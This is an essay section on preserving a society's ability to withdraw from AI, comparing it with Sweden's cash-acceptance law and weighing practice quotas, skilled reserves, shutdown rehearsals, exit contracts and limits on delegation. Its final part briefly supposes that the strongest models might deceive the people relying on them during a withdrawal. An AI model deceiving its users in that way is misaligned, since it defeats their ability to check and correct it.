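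Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, has required food shops and pharmacies to accept cash at staffed checkouts since 1 July 2026, for payments of up to 5,920 kronor. Shops are exempt if handling cash would endanger staff or cost so much that the shop might have to close. The Riksdag Committee on Finance's *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt* explains that no authority checks whether shops comply. The Riksdag also required banks to provide places where people can deposit cash, and services for shops that need change, according to its *The possibility to use cash to be improved*.

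The duty changed little for shops when it passed. In a 2024 trade survey, 97% of grocery sellers already accepted cash, according to the Swedish Government's bill of the same name (2026). The Council on Legislation, which reviews bills, advised against the duty, and the Social Democrats, who supported it, called it mainly "normative". But the government wanted to prevent a future decline in acceptance, and imposing a duty that nearly everyone already meets is much easier than making shops rebuild what they have dismantled.

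Sweden has also made its electronic payments harder to disrupt. On the same day, banks, card companies and shops extended offline card payments for food, medicine and fuel, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026). The customer inserts a physical card and enters its PIN. The chip can then approve the purchase by itself, up to a limit, and the terminal stores the payment until the connection returns. The system should cope with disruptions of up to seven days, according to the Riksbank's *Offline payments*. The Riksbank also requires banks and payment companies to be able to keep operating in a crisis, and it advises households to keep about 1,000 kronor in cash per adult.

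This fallback is weaker than it looks. In mid-2025 Bankomat, which runs the banks' cash machines, took over transporting its own cash. The Riksbank reports that between May and September up to 30% of Bankomat's machines were out of service at times, and that some counties had only one or a few still working. Yet the banks met their legal target, which requires 99.7% of the population to live within 25 km of a place to withdraw cash. They met it partly because the target counts ICA supermarkets, where only customers of two banks can get cash.

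The banks could close 838 cash machines in the three largest cities and still meet the legal target for access, by one official calculation, so the target doesn't guarantee capacity. A network that handles about one shop purchase in twenty would probably fail if everybody needed cash in the same week.

### Regular practice without AI

Hardly anyone has tested similar measures for AI, but we can roughly estimate what some of them would cost. An employer could require staff to do some of their work unaided. If AI makes people *m* times as fast, the cost depends on whether the rule counts tasks or hours:

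- Doing 5% of tasks unaided increases the time needed for all the work by 5% × (*m* − 1).
- Spending 5% of working hours unaided, or two hours a week, reduces output by 5% × (1 − 1/*m*).

| How much faster people work with AI | Extra time if they do 5% of tasks unaided | Lost output if they spend 5% of hours unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 1.25% | 1% |
| 2 times | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 times | 45% | 4.5% |
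| 100 times | 495% | 4.95% |

Requiring people to do a quota of tasks without AI becomes too expensive once AI is much better than they are, but a quota of unaided hours never reduces output by more than 5%. The common objection that practice is too expensive is stronger when AI does the whole job without anyone's help, because the employer then has no staff whose hours it could set aside and would have to pay people purely to practise.

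Nobody knows how many hours of unaided practice any job needs. In the model by Park and colleagues, people who did a fifth of their work unaided still ended up with less than a third of an expert's skill. Casner's results suggest that people should practise diagnosis and planning more than routine movements. For a programmer, that would mean finding a fault in an unfamiliar system rather than writing routine code.

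Employers would pay for this practice, so a competitor that skipped it would gain an advantage of a few per cent. A regulator can remove that advantage by requiring every firm in the country to practise, but it can't require this of competitors abroad. The rules would also have to protect people from looking bad while they practise. A programmer whose manager counts finished tasks has the same reason to avoid unaided work as a pilot who fears the monitoring software.

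### People who stay skilled on purpose

A country could pay a few people to work without AI all the time, instead of asking everyone to practise a little. The Polar Inuit got the kayak back from people who had never given it up, and in Lambiotte's model a non-user's skill counts about three times as much as an AI user's. If AI makes people ten times as fast and 1% of a profession works without it, the profession loses only 0.9% of its output.

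A small group could retrain a large profession if it had enough time. If each skilled person can train two others at once, training takes two years, and graduates start teaching immediately, the number of skilled people triples every two years. A group that starts as 1% of the profession would then grow to 81% in eight years, and one that starts as 0.1% would take about four years longer. But if training takes ten years, as it can for a specialist doctor, the 1% group would need forty years. Professions that take longer to learn would therefore need a much larger starting group to recover as quickly.

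People who keep practicing without AI would have to do real work, because exercises tend to cover only familiar problems. This is awkward in medicine, where some patients might get worse care so that others could later have doctors who can work without AI. Hospitals could ask for volunteers, or give the group work in which AI makes little difference.

No single firm would benefit much from paying for such a group, so the government would probably have to. The shogunate similarly paid stipends to Nagahama's gunsmiths, although its purpose was control. The group's pay would also have to keep up with what people earn using AI, or its best members would leave.

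### Training newcomers before they use AI

Casner and colleagues warn that their findings on hand-flying apply only to pilots who mastered it first. If new pilots learned less of it, occasional practice might no longer be enough. This is a strong reason to make sure newcomers to other professions learn the basics too.

Firms may have little interest in doing this. Rohde's *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes "capability debt", which builds up when an organisation maintains its output by cutting the training and review that produce skilled people. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure the size of this debt. It relies partly on a 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19%, and AI has improved a great deal since then. This improvement weakens Rohde's claim that firms overestimate how much AI can replace. But it makes the worry about training more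 serious, because a firm with better AI has even less reason to hire beginners.

Two years of training without AI would take up 5% of a forty-year career, but would reduce its output by less than 5% because beginners produce little. A firm that pays for the training may lose the trainee to a competitor, so governments could subsidise the training, or licensing bodies could require it of everyone who enters a profession.

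It might be better to require an exam taken without AI than to ban AI during training, since tools like the Turkish tutoring chatbot seem to do little harm to learning. Schools could then use whatever teaches best, as long as students could do the work unaided at the end.

### Rehearsed shutdowns

An organisation could also switch its AI off for a while and see what stops working. The Finnish accounting firm might have learned what its program did if it had tried this while the program was still available.

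Surprise tests have a military precedent. In 1997 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff tested military communications in an unannounced exercise, which exposed serious vulnerabilities to cyber attack, according to Lawfare's *Manual Procedures As Protection Against Cyber Threats*.

AI reportedly saved about 2.2% of American work hours in May 2026. At that level of reliance, shutting it down for one week a year would lose about 0.04% of the year's work. If AI did nine tenths of the work, the same shutdown would lose about 1.7%. The organisation would bear most of this loss, but its customers would wait longer. A hospital would need to rehearse in one department at a time and keep the AI ready to restart.

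A short rehearsal can make withdrawal look easier than it would be. People can put tasks off until the AI returns, as in the South Korean study, and some faults take months to appear, as happened at the Finnish firm. An annual week without AI would miss some of the worst problems. Longer shutdowns in a few offices would be more informative than a single day across the whole organisation.

### Contracts and software that allow exit

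To avoid a removal as slow as the Pentagon's removal of Claude, a customer could keep its instructions and data in formats that other models can use, and regularly run some of its work on another model. It could also insist on a contract that guarantees a notice period, a fixed price while it switches models, and access to its records afterwards.

The customer would pay for the extra engineering and might lose a discount for committing to one supplier. But the customer would gain bargaining power even without a withdrawal, so this measure is the easiest to justify on ordinary business grounds. The measure mostly helps customers switch from one AI model to another, though. The right to keep old records is probably more useful for working without AI, since the Finnish accountants relearned their task from such records.

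### A legal right to service without AI

A law could let people insist that a human handle their medical appointment, benefit claim or bank loan. This would protect those who distrust AI or struggle to use it. It would also force organisations to keep some staff who can do the work, much as Sweden's law makes shops keep a till for cash.

Sweden's experience suggests passing such a law early, while most organisations could still comply easily. It also suggests that exemptions and weak enforcement could leave people with a right they can't use. If only one customer in a thousand asked for a human, staff would get almost no practice. They could also read out what an AI recommends, so the law would have to cover how they reach a decision, which is much harder to check than whether a shop takes banknotes.

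Organisations would probably pass the cost on to all their customers. Customers would hardly notice this when AI is only slightly cheaper than a person. When it is a hundred times cheaper, other customers may reasonably ask why they should pay for someone else's preference. The best answer is that they are also buying insurance, but this is convincing only if the human staff could expand the service in an emergency.

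### Limits on what people may delegate

Governments could forbid organisations from handing certain functions to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegating authority to AI doesn't permanently disempower people as long as they keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions able to change the arrangement. These conditions are a useful test for choosing which functions to restrict. It would make sense to start with those a country needs to carry out a withdrawal, such as deciding to withdraw, checking what AI systems are doing, restarting the electricity grid and training teachers.

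Legal responsibility isn't enough, as the Finnish accountants' unchecked tax forms showed. A limit would have to require people to do some of the work themselves. The FAA says pilots must be able to fly by hand at any time, even for an entire flight, and recommends testing this regularly.

This measure could have the biggest downside, because it gives up AI's help in some of the most important work. If AI could restart a failed grid faster than engineers, a strict limit would mean longer blackouts. A compromise would be to let AI run the grid on most days but have engineers regularly take over.

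### Skills that nobody misses

People have lost many skills without regretting it. Nobody in Japan still makes matchlocks the old way, and this harms no one's safety or income. A society that tried to preserve every skill that AI replaced would waste a lot of effort and keep people doing dull work for the sake of a withdrawal that might never happen.

This is a good argument for preserving skills selectively. A skill is worth preserving if people would badly need it after a withdrawal, if relearning it would take longer than they could wait, and if nobody else is likely to maintain it. Diagnosing a serious illness probably meets these conditions, but formatting a spreadsheet doesn't, because people could relearn it within days. Celestial navigation is a borderline case because amateurs still practice it, but preserving it takes so little effort that the Navy doesn't need a strong reason to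 do so.

### An economy that has outgrown its people

A more serious problem is that the work itself will change. Suppose AI lets a country run ten times as much software as its programmers could maintain by hand. Even if every programmer kept their skills, they could maintain only a tenth of it once the AI was gone. North Korean farmers had a similar problem, because older methods had never fed so many people.

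Practice alone can't solve this. A country would have to decide in advance which tenth of the software it needs most, and make sure people can run that part without the rest. Some new services would have no older method to return to, because people never provided them by hand. The country could keep those out of essential systems, or accept losing them.

A fallback could therefore keep people fed, treated and paid during a withdrawal, but it couldn't preserve the standard of living that AI had made possible. Politicians who promise that a country can leave AI whenever it likes should say whether they are promising only these essentials or the same standard of living.

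### Using AI to leave AI

AI could make withdrawal easier, since it may be good at much of the preparation. It could teach people skills they have lost, write manuals for systems that nobody fully understands, and simplify software so that a small human team can maintain it. It could also interview experienced staff before they retire and turn their explanations into exercises. AI should get better at this work as it becomes more capable, so even as it deepens dependence, it could also reduce the time needed to withdraw.

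The evidence so far is limited. The Turkish students' exam results suggest that an AI tutor can avoid damaging skills, but they don't yet show that it can rebuild them faster than a teacher. Current models may well do better, but nobody seems to have tested them with adults relearning a profession.

Even if AI could write an entire manual for a power grid in an afternoon, engineers would still need months or years to learn how to use it. They would discover what the manual leaves out only by trying to run the grid from it. AI could at least create realistic simulations in which people could acquire tacit knowledge.

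Whether people can trust AI to help them give it up depends on why they are leaving. They can use the best model available if they are worried about lost skills or high prices, but if they fear that the strongest models are deceiving them, they can't rely on those models to rewrite the software that will run the country afterwards. They would have to use older models they trusted more, or check the new software by methods that don't depend on trusting the model that wrote it.

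A country giving up advanced AI would first have to find out which essential services use it, and simplify and document those services while the AI still runs. It could then train people, starting with the teachers, and have them run each service without the AI for long enough to expose failures that develop slowly. It would remove the AI from a service only after that trial.
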